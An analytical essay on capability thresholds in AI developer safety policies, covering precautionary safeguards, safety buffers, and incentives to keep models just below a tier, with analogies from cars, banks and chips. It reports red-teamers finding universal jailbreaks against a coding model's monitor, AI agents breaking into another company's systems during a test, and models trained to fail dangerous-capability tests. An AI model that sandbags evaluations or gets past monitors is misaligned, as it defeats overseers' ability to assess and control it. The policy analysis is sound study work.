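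The trial fits Anthropic's threshold unusually well. The threshold concerns significant help to people with basic technical training, and four fifths of the participants were studying or had studied science or engineering. The AI group could use both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had just placed in different tiers. Participants could switch freely between companies' models, though, so the results don't separate the effects of the two. Even so, the trial doesn't settle whether the threshold was crossed. It makes a very large effect for the average beginner unlikely, but help that multiplies success by 1.4 may or may not count as significant, and the true multiplier could easily be 1, meaning no effect, or 2.

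The results also come from models that developers have since replaced. The trial ended on 22 August 2025 and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic also released newer models during the trial, and participants got access to them partway through. Anthropic cites the release of newer models as a reason such studies leave the question open. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since later models and better tools could help beginners more.

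Expert panels are faster, but they can be very small. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached the company's threshold for novel weapons. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that decision and found that it rested mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. Some of these exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, one unusually impressed or unimpressed expert could change the result.

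### Treating doubt as a crossing

If a developer can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can apply the stronger safeguards anyway. Anthropic's 2025 policy required this unless the company could show that the model was "sufficiently below" the threshold. When the company applied the stronger safeguards, it also had to check that the model didn't need the level above them.

This is how Opus 4 came under ASL-3 in May 2025. It clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests, and several outside testers said it behaved unlike any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, though it had not determined that it did. It released the model while still evaluating it, and said it might return to ASL-2 protections if they proved to be enough. As a further precaution, Anthropic based its decision on the scores achieved by any of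 the many versions of each model it had tested during training, not only on those of the finished product.

A simple calculation shows when this kind of precaution makes sense. Let *q* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *L* the expected loss from leaving a dangerous model under the weaker safeguards, and *C* the cost of giving a harmless model the stronger ones. Waiting has an expected loss of *qL*, and acting has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*C*. Acting is better when

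*q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If withholding stricter safeguards from a model that needs them is 19 times as bad as applying them to a model that doesn't, the developer should apply them as soon as the probability that the model needs them exceeds 5 percent. Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently below" doesn't specify a probability threshold, so outsiders can't tell how much doubt the company tolerates.

The formula also explains why precaution is easier at some levels than at others. Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", but it doubts that this will remain true at higher levels. It cites RAND, which considers the highest of its five security levels "currently not possible". That level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. When *C* is that large, a company needs to be much surer that a model is dangerous before it acts, and it can't be that sure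 in the zone of ambiguity.

Precaution also weakens a company's case when it asks others to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but saying that a danger can't be ruled out is less persuasive than demonstrating it. Anthropic draws this conclusion about its own decisions in biology.

OpenAI faced a similar decision over Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

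In response to those few days of results, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, tightened protection of the weights, and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It also planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations. On 18 August, OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Safety research had priority in the move.

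It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the doubt about Astra, because OpenAI also cited an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved in that incident. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

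By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to designate Astra as Critical. The model had scored 100 percent on a public benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and it warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

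The doubt about Astra lasted 25 days, while in biology Anthropic still considered the evidence ambiguous nine months after it had released Opus 4. One likely reason is that a computer attack can be tested directly. Once a model has broken into a browser on a test machine, nobody has to guess whether it could do so. No company can ethically run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. (OpenAI still had to judge whether success against a few systems meant that Astra could attack "many" of them, as its definition requires.)

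The precaution was justified for Astra, because further tests confirmed what OpenAI had suspected. There is no comparable confirmation for Opus 4. Two cases are too few to show how often companies will apply strong safeguards to models that don't need them, but Anthropic expected this to happen. A footnote in its policy says that models may spend a "substantial period" not demonstrably close to the threshold while the company still can't rule out the risk.

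### Leaving a margin below the line

A developer can also decide in advance how much uncertainty to allow for by setting a safety buffer, a margin below the threshold within which stronger safeguards or further tests are already required. Suppose the errors in the test used by Larch's developer follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the developer adds safeguards only when a score reaches the threshold of 60, it will miss half of all models whose true capability is exactly 60, because half of the errors are negative.

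To miss at most 5 percent of the models that have crossed, the developer needs a lower trigger. On a bell curve, 5 percent of results fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. The buffer is therefore 1.645 × 4, or about 6.6 points, which puts the trigger at 53.4. Models above 60 are even less likely to be missed, so 5 percent is the worst case.

| True capability | Chance of stronger safeguards, no buffer | Chance with a buffer of 6.6 points |
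|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 20% |
| 54 | 7% | 56% |
| 56 | 16% | 74% |
| 58 | 31% | 87% |
| 60 | 50% | 95% |
| 62 | 69% | 98% |

None of the models in the upper four rows needed the stronger safeguards, but with the buffer, a model at 56 gets them about three times out of four. If models are spread evenly between 30 and 60, the share that get stronger safeguards unnecessarily rises from 5 percent to 22 percent. In return, the share of models between 60 and 90 that the developer misses falls from 5 percent to 0.3 percent. Whether this is worth it depends on *C* and *L*, as it does for precautionary activation. Missing at most 1 percent would require a buffer of 9.3 points, which would give more models stronger safeguards unnecessarily. A more accurate test would reduce that number, since halving the error also halves the buffer.

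The buffer should cover improvement between tests as well as test error. Larch gained 4 points in a month, so if its developer tests monthly, the buffer should be 10.6 points, with 6.6 for error and 4 for growth. At that rate, testing every six months would require 24 points for growth and a total buffer of 30.6. That is wider than the entire tier from 30 to 60, so every model in the tier would already be inside the buffer. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for full testing after six months of accumulated improvements in how people use models, or sooner if a model's performance improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in training computation. The policy also left some margin for customers adapting a model, or thieves improving a stolen copy, in the months after a test.

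Version 3.1 of Google's framework uses alert thresholds as its buffer. They should warn Google if a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before its next full assessment. If faster progress makes this buffer inadequate, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. When a model reaches the threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and then draws up a response plan. Most plans will include safeguards, but reaching the threshold doesn't automatically trigger stronger ones. If the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, Google may raise the alert threshold instead.

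An alert threshold is a weak constraint if a company can move it after a model reaches it. But there is a good reason to allow such changes, because if an early test turns out to be too easy, every new model will pass it and the alert will become uninformative. If the company published the old and new thresholds and its reasons for the change, outsiders could more easily tell whether the change was justified or just convenient.

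Using the margin to trigger more tests can also greatly reduce the number of models that get safeguards they don't need. Suppose that every model that scores above 53.4 takes a second test with an error of 1 point. That test needs a buffer of 1.6 points, so fewer than 6 percent of the models between 30 and 60 would get unneeded safeguards. But either test could miss a model exactly at the threshold, which raises the risk of missing it from 5 percent to almost 10 percent if the errors are independent. This approach works only when a more accurate test exists and doesn't take long. OpenAI had such tests for Astra. In biology, the more accurate test was a laboratory trial that took eight weeks, plus another six months until publication, and still gave no clear answer. A developer that wants to release a model in the meantime has to choose its safeguards without knowing the result.

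Even a well-chosen buffer only moves the cliff, here from 60 to 53.4, so two models that score 53 and 54 now get very different protection. The highest residual risk also falls only slightly. In the example with safeguards that prevent half of the harm, it falls by 11 percent, from 30 for a model just below the old line to 26.7 for one that is truly just below the new line. The buffer reduces this risk more if danger rises steeply just before the threshold, because the steepest part is then in the better-protected tier.

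The developer has to add a tier to make the drop smaller. If a new tier begins at 45 with safeguards that prevent 80 percent of the harm, the highest residual risk falls from 30 to 22.5, and the largest drop at a boundary falls from 27 to 13.5. Google's Tracked Capability Levels could work this way. For weapons, the tracked level covers attacks that could do "significant but not severe" harm. When a model reaches it, Google must develop and test safeguards, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model externally. It doesn't have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, which the critical level requires. The framework has no tracked level for cyberattacks, so a model that reaches the critical level there goes from no required safeguards of this kind straight to the full set.

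## The incentive to keep a model just below a tier

A developer that lowers a model's score from 62 to 59 avoids all the added safeguards of a tier that starts at 60, while lowering it from 80 to 77 avoids none of them. A tier boundary therefore rewards developers for ending up just below it. Economists have looked for this response in other fields by checking for bunching, an unusual concentration of cases just on the more favorable side of a threshold, and have found it among cars and banks. For AI models, the evidence so far comes mostly from one insider.

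### The empty band above a threshold

Let *C* be the cost of crossing into a higher tier, and let each extra point of capability be worth *b* to the developer. A model released *d* points above the threshold earns *bd* more than one released just below it, but costs *C* more. Crossing pays only if

*d* > *C*/*b*.

A developer that cares only about profit will therefore never release a model less than *C*/*b* points above the line.

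If crossing the threshold of 60 costs $80 million and each point is worth $10 million, the band empty of models is 8 points wide, from 60 to 68. Larch, at 62, would gain $20 million from its two extra points, so its developer is $60 million better off holding it just under 60. At 68 the developer breaks even, and at 75 crossing is profitable. If the developers' best models would otherwise have been spread along the scale at one per point, about eight of them would be held just below 60.

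The band is narrower for later models, which can reuse most of the safeguards. If safeguards cost $80 million for the first model to cross the threshold and $20 million for the next, the band shrinks from 8 points to 2. Fast progress also limits how long a developer holds back. At Larch's pace of 4 points a month, its developer could clear the 8-point band in two months.

The incentive is much stronger when the safeguards for the next tier are extremely expensive or don't exist yet. If crossing meant a pause that cost $1 billion, the band would be 100 points wide, the length of the entire scale, so no developer would cross by choice.

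A continuous schedule leaves no such gap. Suppose safeguards cost $2 million more for every extra point, wherever the model is on the scale. No score is then a special place to stop, but each point is now worth $8 million to the developer instead of $10 million. Suppose also that, at a score of 62, training the model up by one more point costs $10 million, and that this cost changes by $1 million with each point. Without the schedule, the developer stops at 62. With it, the developer stops at 60, where the next point costs $8 million. A second developer whose training costs reach $10 million a point at 80 would stop at 78. Both give up two points, and both models are slightly less dangerous as a result. (Either developer could still shade its risk estimate, but each point of shading would save only $2 million.)

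### Four ways to end up below the line

The calculation so far assumes that the developer makes the model less capable. The developer could instead redefine the threshold, decline to acknowledge evidence that the model has crossed it, or test the model less thoroughly, for example by giving it fewer attempts or no tools. These three options leave the model just as dangerous, but with weaker safeguards.

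Those three are also cheaper. Cutting Larch back from 62 to just under 60 costs its developer $20 million in lost capability. Leaving it at 62 and labelling it as below 60 costs nothing unless someone finds out, so the developer will prefer to mislabel it if it expects fines and the loss of customers and staff to cost it less than $20 million.

For a model at 75, cutting back would cost $150 million, far more than the $80 million for the safeguards, so no developer would do it. A false label would still save the $80 million. Real reductions should therefore happen only within 8 points of the line, but developers are tempted to mislabel any model above it. The evidence limits mislabelling. If the test has a typical error of 4 points, a developer can plausibly argue that a 62 is really a 59, but would struggle to argue the same for a 75.

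People can take any of these routes without bad faith. Testers run out of time, and companies have good reasons to revise thresholds that turn out to measure the wrong thing, so single cases are hard to interpret. METR's figure of 1.97, just under Anthropic's research threshold of 2, is consistent with bunching, but it could easily have arisen by chance, and Anthropic soon declared the threshold met anyway.

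### Pressure at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea of these policies in 2023 and led the rewrite of Anthropic's. When the new version came out in February 2026, he published his own account of what had gone wrong with the old one.

Karnofsky was worried about the thresholds above ASL-3, which covered more advanced help with weapons and automated AI research. People understood the safeguards for those levels to include protecting the model's weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching such capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing development or slowing it drastically. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to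 the company, with little public benefit in his view. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track, though he didn't think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky isn't neutral. He had spent about a year pushing for the change he was defending, which gave him a reason to stress the pressure, and he works for the company whose decisions he called reasonable. But his account fits the model well. He thinks Anthropic built better filters than it otherwise would have because ASL-3 set an ambitious but achievable requirement that filters withstand attempts to get around them. The threshold produced safeguards when its requirements were moderately hard to meet, but when they were extremely hard to meet, the pressure shifted to the risk assessment.

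His statement that no call was unreasonable doesn't rule out bias. When the evidence is ambiguous, "crossed" and "not crossed" can both be reasonable, and pressure can tip the decision. Suppose a company makes five such calls, each as uncertain as a coin toss. If it judges fairly, the chance that all five come out as "not crossed" is 1 in 32. An outsider who saw that result would have grounds to suspect bias, even if the company could defend each decision separately.

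The new policy reduces *C* by dropping the implied commitment to pause. Karnofsky expects this to make honest risk reports easier to write, since a worrying conclusion no longer has such drastic consequences. That is probably right, but if crossing a threshold has no consequences, a developer has no reason to protect its models better, just as it has no reason to misjudge them. Karnofsky responds that missing a public goal would still embarrass the company and annoy its leadership, though he is unsure whether that will be enough.

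### Cars just above a tax line

Car ratings give a clearer picture because there are many more of them. The US Gas Guzzler Tax on inefficient cars falls in steps as fuel economy improves. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) gives the example of a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon, which incurs a tax of $4,500. At 14.4 miles per gallon, the tax would be $5,400.

Between 1991 and 2009, the tax steps stayed at the same ratings, all ending in .5. Sallee and Slemrod counted 150 taxed models just on the low-tax side of a step, with ratings ending in .5, and 99 just on the high-tax side, with ratings ending in .4. If both endings were equally likely, a split favouring the low-tax side at least this heavily would occur by chance about 7 times in 10,000. Including ratings another 0.1 away on each side brings the counts to 295 on the low-tax side and 200 on the high-tax side.

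They then checked whether something about engines favours ratings that end in .5. Light trucks, which are exempt from the tax, and cars efficient enough to escape it showed no bunching. Among the taxed cars, models with higher sales were more likely to be on the favourable side of a cutoff, as expected if adjusting a design has a fixed cost that the automaker can spread over more cars.

Most of this bunching probably reflects real changes to the cars. An automaker gains little by repeating a test in the hope of a better result, because US rules require it to report all valid tests and average them. Small changes late in production, such as lighter parts, low-friction lubricants or a spoiler, work better.

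The changes are real, but they are a poor way to save fuel. Over 150,000 miles, a car that gets 14.5 miles per gallon burns about 72 gallons less than one that gets 14.4. An automaker would be willing to spend up to $12.50 per gallon saved to avoid $900 in tax. Sallee and Slemrod conclude that this kind of adjustment does more economic harm than good.

Owners can also undo some changes. Certain manual cars force the driver to shift from first gear to fourth at some speeds. According to Sallee and Slemrod, the popular consensus is that automakers install this feature to reduce the tax, and other companies sell kits that they say disable it. Similarly, an AI developer could train a model to perform worse on dangerous tasks, and a customer could restore the ability with further training.

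Bunching doesn't require a tax. American cars carry a label that gives fuel economy in whole numbers, so a rating of 29.49 appears as 29 and one of 29.50 as 30. Sallee and Slemrod found that automakers also adjust their cars to get the higher number on the label. Finer danger ratings that didn't affect safeguards could likewise distort a developer's assessments if the developer published them and customers or regulators cared about them.

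### Banks that shrink in December

The car test measures a design that stays the same for the whole model year, whereas banks are tested mainly on data from one day. Since the financial crisis, the world's most important banks have had to hold extra capital to absorb losses, based on a score for how much damage their failure would do. The score determines a bank's tier, or "bucket", and moving up a bucket raises its capital requirement by 0.5 to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets. A bank with $1 trillion of such assets would need at least $5 billion more capital.

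SUERF's *Is window dressing by banks systemically important* points out that 10 of the 12 indicators behind the score, carrying nearly 87 percent of its weight, use year-end data. A bank can therefore shrink its activities for a few days at the end of December, report a lower score, and grow again in January. Because the score depends on a bank's size relative to the others, each bank that shrinks also raises its rivals' scores, which gives them more reason to shrink too.

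Banks do contract at the end of the year, but not necessarily to lower their scores. Clients trade less over the holidays, and other rules also use year-end figures. To separate these causes, *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) studied 70 of the largest banks from 2010 to 2022. It compared banks close to a bucket threshold with banks further away, before and after the surcharge rules took effect in 2016. Holidays affect both groups, but only banks near a threshold can gain much from a small cut in their scores.

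The two groups behaved much alike before the rules. Afterwards, the banks near a threshold cut their year-end holdings of derivatives traded outside exchanges significantly more than the others. Naylor and colleagues estimate that the surcharge rules reduced the face value of these contracts by about €30 trillion, about 5 percent of the world total and half of the year-end contraction. These derivatives make up less than 7 percent of a bank's score. The results for repos, a form of short-term lending against securities, pointed the same way but were less robust.

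The cuts also change which tier banks end up in. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that year-end cuts lowered capital requirements for up to 13 banks in the European Union between 2014 and 2020, and kept three of them off the list of important banks altogether. Kamil Pliszka and Carina Schlam of Germany's central bank found that the listed banks cut their year-end exposures by about twice as much as other banks and reversed the cuts early the next year (abstract quoted in himaginary, 2025, *G-SIBsはウィンドウ・ドレッシング行動を取っているか*). The pattern was strongest among banks near a threshold and those that already had a high surcharge.

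The large American banks dispute this. Their association, the Financial Services Forum, examined US data from 2018 to 2023 in *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* and concluded that there is no "clear, compelling, and incontrovertible case" for systematic manipulation by its members. That is a demanding standard, and the association has an interest in finding no manipulation. Berry, Khan and Rezende found in *How Do Global Systemically Important Banks* that the scores of the listed US banks fall more in the fourth quarter than those of other banks. They also tested predictions specific to the US rules, including that banks would do less to reduce indicators measured as averages, and the results supported those predictions. The evidence favours manipulation, although nobody can say how much of any one bank's December contraction is deliberate.

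### Smaller steps for the surcharge

The US Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposes that banks report annual averages for certain indicators they now measure on a single date, so a few days of low activity in December would matter much less. The Federal Reserve also wants the surcharge to rise in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026).

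If Larch's $80 million jump at 60 were split into five jumps of $16 million, at 60, 66, 72, 78 and 84, each would have an empty band of 1.6 points above it. The five bands together would still be 8 points wide, but a developer would give up at most 1.6 points of capability to stay below a line, instead of up to 8. If models are spread evenly, the total capability that developers hold back would fall by 80 percent. The reward for mislabelling a model by one tier would also fall by 80 percent, from $80 million to $16 million.

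The Federal Reserve had already proposed steps of 0.1 points in 2023. *Risk.net* reported in *Banks fear G-Sib tweak will increase capital volatility* that senior bankers complained of "death by one thousand cuts", because banks would cross boundaries much more often. The Federal Reserve has since decided to rescind that proposal. Its board voted 6–1 on 19 March 2026 to put the new one out for comment until 18 June.

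The new rule was not yet final at the beginning of December. In November, the Federal Reserve asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over the new capital rules because they were still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). On 1 December, its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected to finalise the surcharge framework shortly, but the Federal Reserve gave no date (EconoTimes, 2026, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). Bankers no longer expect major changes to the text, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026).

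Even once the rule takes effect, it won't isolate the effect of smaller steps, because it would also change how the score is calculated. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) puts the resulting fall in the average surcharge at 0.4 percentage points, from 2.7 to 2.3 percent. If banks stop shrinking in December, the averaging, the smaller steps and the lower surcharge could all be responsible.

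### Chips and training runs

Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market are an example closer to AI. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached both of two limits, one on processing performance and one on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second, the speed of Nvidia's A100. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering the A800, which had the same processing performance but a connection speed of only 400 gigabytes per second. It later released the H800, a similarly modified version of its next chip, the H100.

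Nvidia had actually changed the product, and it said customers couldn't reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit. But the chips remained very useful for the purpose that worried the US government. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the government dropped the limit on connection speed and tightened the limits on processing. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 on the official measure of processing performance, just under one of the new limits, 2,400. This reduction was much larger, leaving the H20 with only about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance. But the H20 still had fast memory, which is very important when a finished model answers questions.

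Changing a product to stay below a threshold lowers the risk only to the extent that the threshold measures what makes the product dangerous. An AI developer could train a model to do badly on the kind of virology questions that decide its tier without reducing its ability to plan and troubleshoot experiments.

Some laws already set thresholds for AI models by the amount of computation used in training. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. There appears to be no published evidence that developers keep models just below either threshold.

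This doesn't rule out clustering just below the thresholds. Car ratings are public to a tenth of a mile per gallon, while AI companies rarely publish exact figures for training computation, and outside estimates can easily be off by a factor of two. A model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations could be estimated at anywhere from 0.45 to 1.8 × 10²⁵, so the estimates would not reveal a cluster just below the threshold. There are also few models near each threshold. The incentive may be weak as well, because the duties above these thresholds are largely testing, documentation and reporting, which is a small *C* for a company that spends tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

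### When staying below is the purpose

Bunching is a benefit of tiers, rather than a defect, when a developer stays below a threshold by making its model less dangerous. A regulator may even make crossing the threshold very burdensome to encourage this.

The United States ran a tiered security programme for chemical plants from 2007 until its legal authority lapsed in July 2023. The government listed about 300 chemicals that terrorists might steal or release, with a threshold quantity for each. Plants that held more than the threshold had to report it, and the government placed those it judged high-risk in one of four tiers with matching security requirements. By the mid-2010s, the Department of Homeland Security counted more than 3,000 facilities that had removed, reduced or altered their holdings of listed chemicals. These changes could move a plant to a lower tier or out of the programme.

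An attack on a chlorine plant can do less damage if the plant keeps less chlorine on site, whatever the owner's motive for reducing the stock. The benefit is smaller if the company only moves the chlorine elsewhere. With a threshold of 6 tonnes, a company could avoid the programme's security rules by splitting a 10-tonne stock evenly between two sites. The worst possible release would be half as large, but there would be two places to attack. Smaller stocks may also require more frequent deliveries by road and rail.

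For AI models, the closest equivalent is to leave hazardous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out documents related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation, and the filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

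These models were small compared with frontier models, and filtering doesn't always work so well. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that its filtering removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge. A larger model may also be able to work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

Filtering is attractive because it separates two kinds of capability with very different values of *b*. Most customers have no use for a model that can help make a pathogen more transmissible. If a point of that ability is worth $1 million and crossing into the next tier costs $80 million, the empty band is 80 points wide, and almost any developer will remove the ability rather than pay to safeguard it. General reasoning skill is worth far more, so developers will keep it and pay for the safeguards.

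Removing dangerous abilities to keep a model below a tier works less well outside biology and chemistry. Companies that repair software flaws and criminals who exploit them need the same skill to find them, so a developer can't remove it for criminals without also removing it for companies. Automated AI research is harder still, because the dangerous ability is the one developers most want. Developers will therefore probably make real reductions mainly in biology and chemistry, and put more pressure on tests and definitions in cybersecurity and AI research.

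### How an outsider could tell the difference

The bank studies suggest checking whether a reduction lasts. If a bank's score falls in December and recovers in January, the December score is a poor measure of its normal size. To check this for a model, an outsider would need to test the version customers use, at times the developer doesn't choose, and again after each update.

A real reduction in capability should also show up on tests that don't determine the tier. Sallee and Slemrod looked for bunching where there was no tax and found none, which helped show that the tax was the cause. Evaluators could similarly compare a model's results on the published tests with its results on unpublished tests of the same subject. If filtering has removed knowledge of dangerous viruses, the model should do badly on both. If it does badly only on the published tests, the developer has probably trained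 it to fail them.

It would also help to require AI developers to report every valid test, as automakers must, but to count the highest score instead of the average. Automakers benefit from a higher rating, so averaging stops them from picking their best run. An AI developer benefits from a lower score and could lower its average by running many half-hearted tests. Anthropic similarly used the best scores among the versions of Opus 4 it had tested.

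Someone should also try to reverse the reduction. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version of the larger one to be dangerous in biology, and reported that even this version stayed below its High threshold. That is much stronger evidence than a low score from the original model, especially since anyone who downloads the weights can attempt the same training. An outsider with access to the model could repeat this test.

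None of these tests detects a moved threshold. To make the change visible, the developer would have to publish the old definition next to the new one and say which of its recent models would have crossed the threshold under each. A developer that declines to declare that a model has crossed a threshold is harder to catch, because the test results may all be accurate. An outsider would need to see the evidence as it stood on the day of the decision, including the views of any staff who disagreed.

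Counting cases worked for cars, but it can't replace this kind of access. About 60 percent of the 249 car models nearest the tax lines were on the favourable side, which was very unlikely to be chance. If six of a developer's ten close calls went in its favour, the share would be the same, but a fair process would produce a result at least that favourable 38 percent of the time.

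## What is bundled into each tier

A model that enters a higher tier needs a bundle of safeguards, all at the same time. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which applied from May 2025 until the rewrite in February 2026, describes the safeguards in ASL-3 and the attackers they were not meant to stop.

### What ASL-3 required

ASL-3 consisted of a deployment standard, which dealt with misuse of a model through Anthropic's products, and a security standard, which dealt with attempts to steal the model's weights.

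The deployment standard required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts to get dangerous help, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. Anthropic needed several layers of defence, so that one layer could stop an attack that got past another. Testers had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get such help consistently. Anthropic also had to find and fix breaches quickly, and to decide in advance what evidence would show that the safeguards were working. Vetted users could have a less restricted version of the model if other controls, such as monitoring and secure access, gave the same assurance. These requirements also applied if a partner company hosted the model.

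For the security standard, Anthropic listed the attackers it wanted to stop and those it didn't.

| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3 security? |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies | Yes |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| Employees without access to the systems that process the weights | Yes |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | No |
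| State programmes that target Anthropic specifically | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | No |

Anthropic expected to meet its ASL-3 security standard by combining encryption, tight limits on access, checks on suppliers' software and hardware, traps for intruders, and break-in tests by independent experts. ASL-2 security only had to stop most opportunistic attackers.

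Anthropic left out the most determined states because it expected further tests to confirm that a model at this level would add little to the harm they can already do. This reasoning makes sense for a state that wants to use the model itself, but a state could also steal the weights and leak them, which would give the novices who gain most from the model access to it without any filters.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic changed the standard so that it no longer covered threats from employees with access to the weights. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined by access rather than skill as employees who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request it for a limited time.

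Anthropic said the danger at this threshold comes from many people using an unguarded model. It considered that more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets around a model's safeguards on many different requests, than through theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights would therefore add little risk. This argument is reasonable about likelihood, but Anthropic can repair a jailbreak within days, whereas it can never take back weights that someone has published.

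### What OpenAI's High and Critical levels require

OpenAI sets the contents of each tier separately for each field, so a model rated High in biology needs different safeguards from one rated High in AI research.

| Field | Required at High | Required at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
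| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | The same halt |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls only | The same halt |

For misuse, OpenAI can argue that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring would catch people before they did much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. For misalignment, it can argue that the model can't act alone, has good values, follows instructions, works under effective oversight, or has no way to take harmful actions. Every plausible route to severe harm needs at least one of these arguments. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards that could support these arguments, but says the examples aren't a checklist.

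OpenAI is more specific about security. At High, it requires practices such as multi-factor authentication, approval of critical changes by several people, staff on call around the clock, and outside audits. It doesn't list which attackers these practices should stop. An auditor can check these practices more easily than Anthropic's broader goals, but a company could follow all of the practices and still not know whether it could keep out a criminal syndicate.

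OpenAI's Critical tier contains little more than an instruction to stop until the company has worked out what the safeguards should be. In April 2025, OpenAI had no models at that level and expected to update the framework before it built one. It still hadn't updated the framework when Astra reached Critical, so it had to work out Astra's protections outside it. Leaving a tier's safeguards undefined removes much of the tier's benefit, because nobody can build them ahead of time.

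### The case for bundling

Filters and weight security depend on each other. Suppose a model without safeguards would do 100 units of harm, and filters prevent 95 percent of that. If there is also a 20 percent chance that someone steals the weights and publishes them, the expected harm is

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24.

Cutting the chance of theft to 1 percent reduces the expected harm to about 6 units. Without filters, the same cut would achieve nothing, since customers could do the full 100 units of harm anyway. Better filters also help more when security is strong. Raising the filters' success rate from 95 to 99 percent removes 13 percent of the expected harm if the chance of theft is 20 percent, and 67 percent if it is 1 percent.

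A single label also helps a large company work towards one goal. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes what it took to make Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks under the old policy. Engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers and keep the filters working as those systems changed. Other staff dealt with complaints about blocked requests, decided who should get an exemption, and made sure that partners selling the model ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a publicly declared goal, some teams would have done their part and others wouldn't, which would have left the models easy to jailbreak. He is less sure that the goal was worth the effort.

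Bundling also makes it harder to quietly drop a weak safeguard. Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed it met ASL-3. When colleagues later proposed changing the filters or granting exemptions, Karnofsky often heard the objection that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. He had pushed to replace the old policy, so he had little reason to exaggerate its benefits.

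This protection is weaker when a bundle specifies results instead of measures. Anthropic rewrote its ASL-3 requirements this way in October 2024 so that it could adapt its safeguards more easily. It could then drop a measure without breaking the standard, as long as it could argue that the remaining measures achieved the same result.

A developer can also use a bundle to excuse a weak safeguard. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards for a coding model released in February 2026, the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. They included training the model to refuse harmful requests, an automated monitor that checks conversations, penalties for suspicious accounts, and identity checks for people who often use the riskier abilities. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks that would get past the monitor, and found six. The UK's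 AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours, and it succeeded on 78 percent of the institute's test requests with up to 200 attempts at each.

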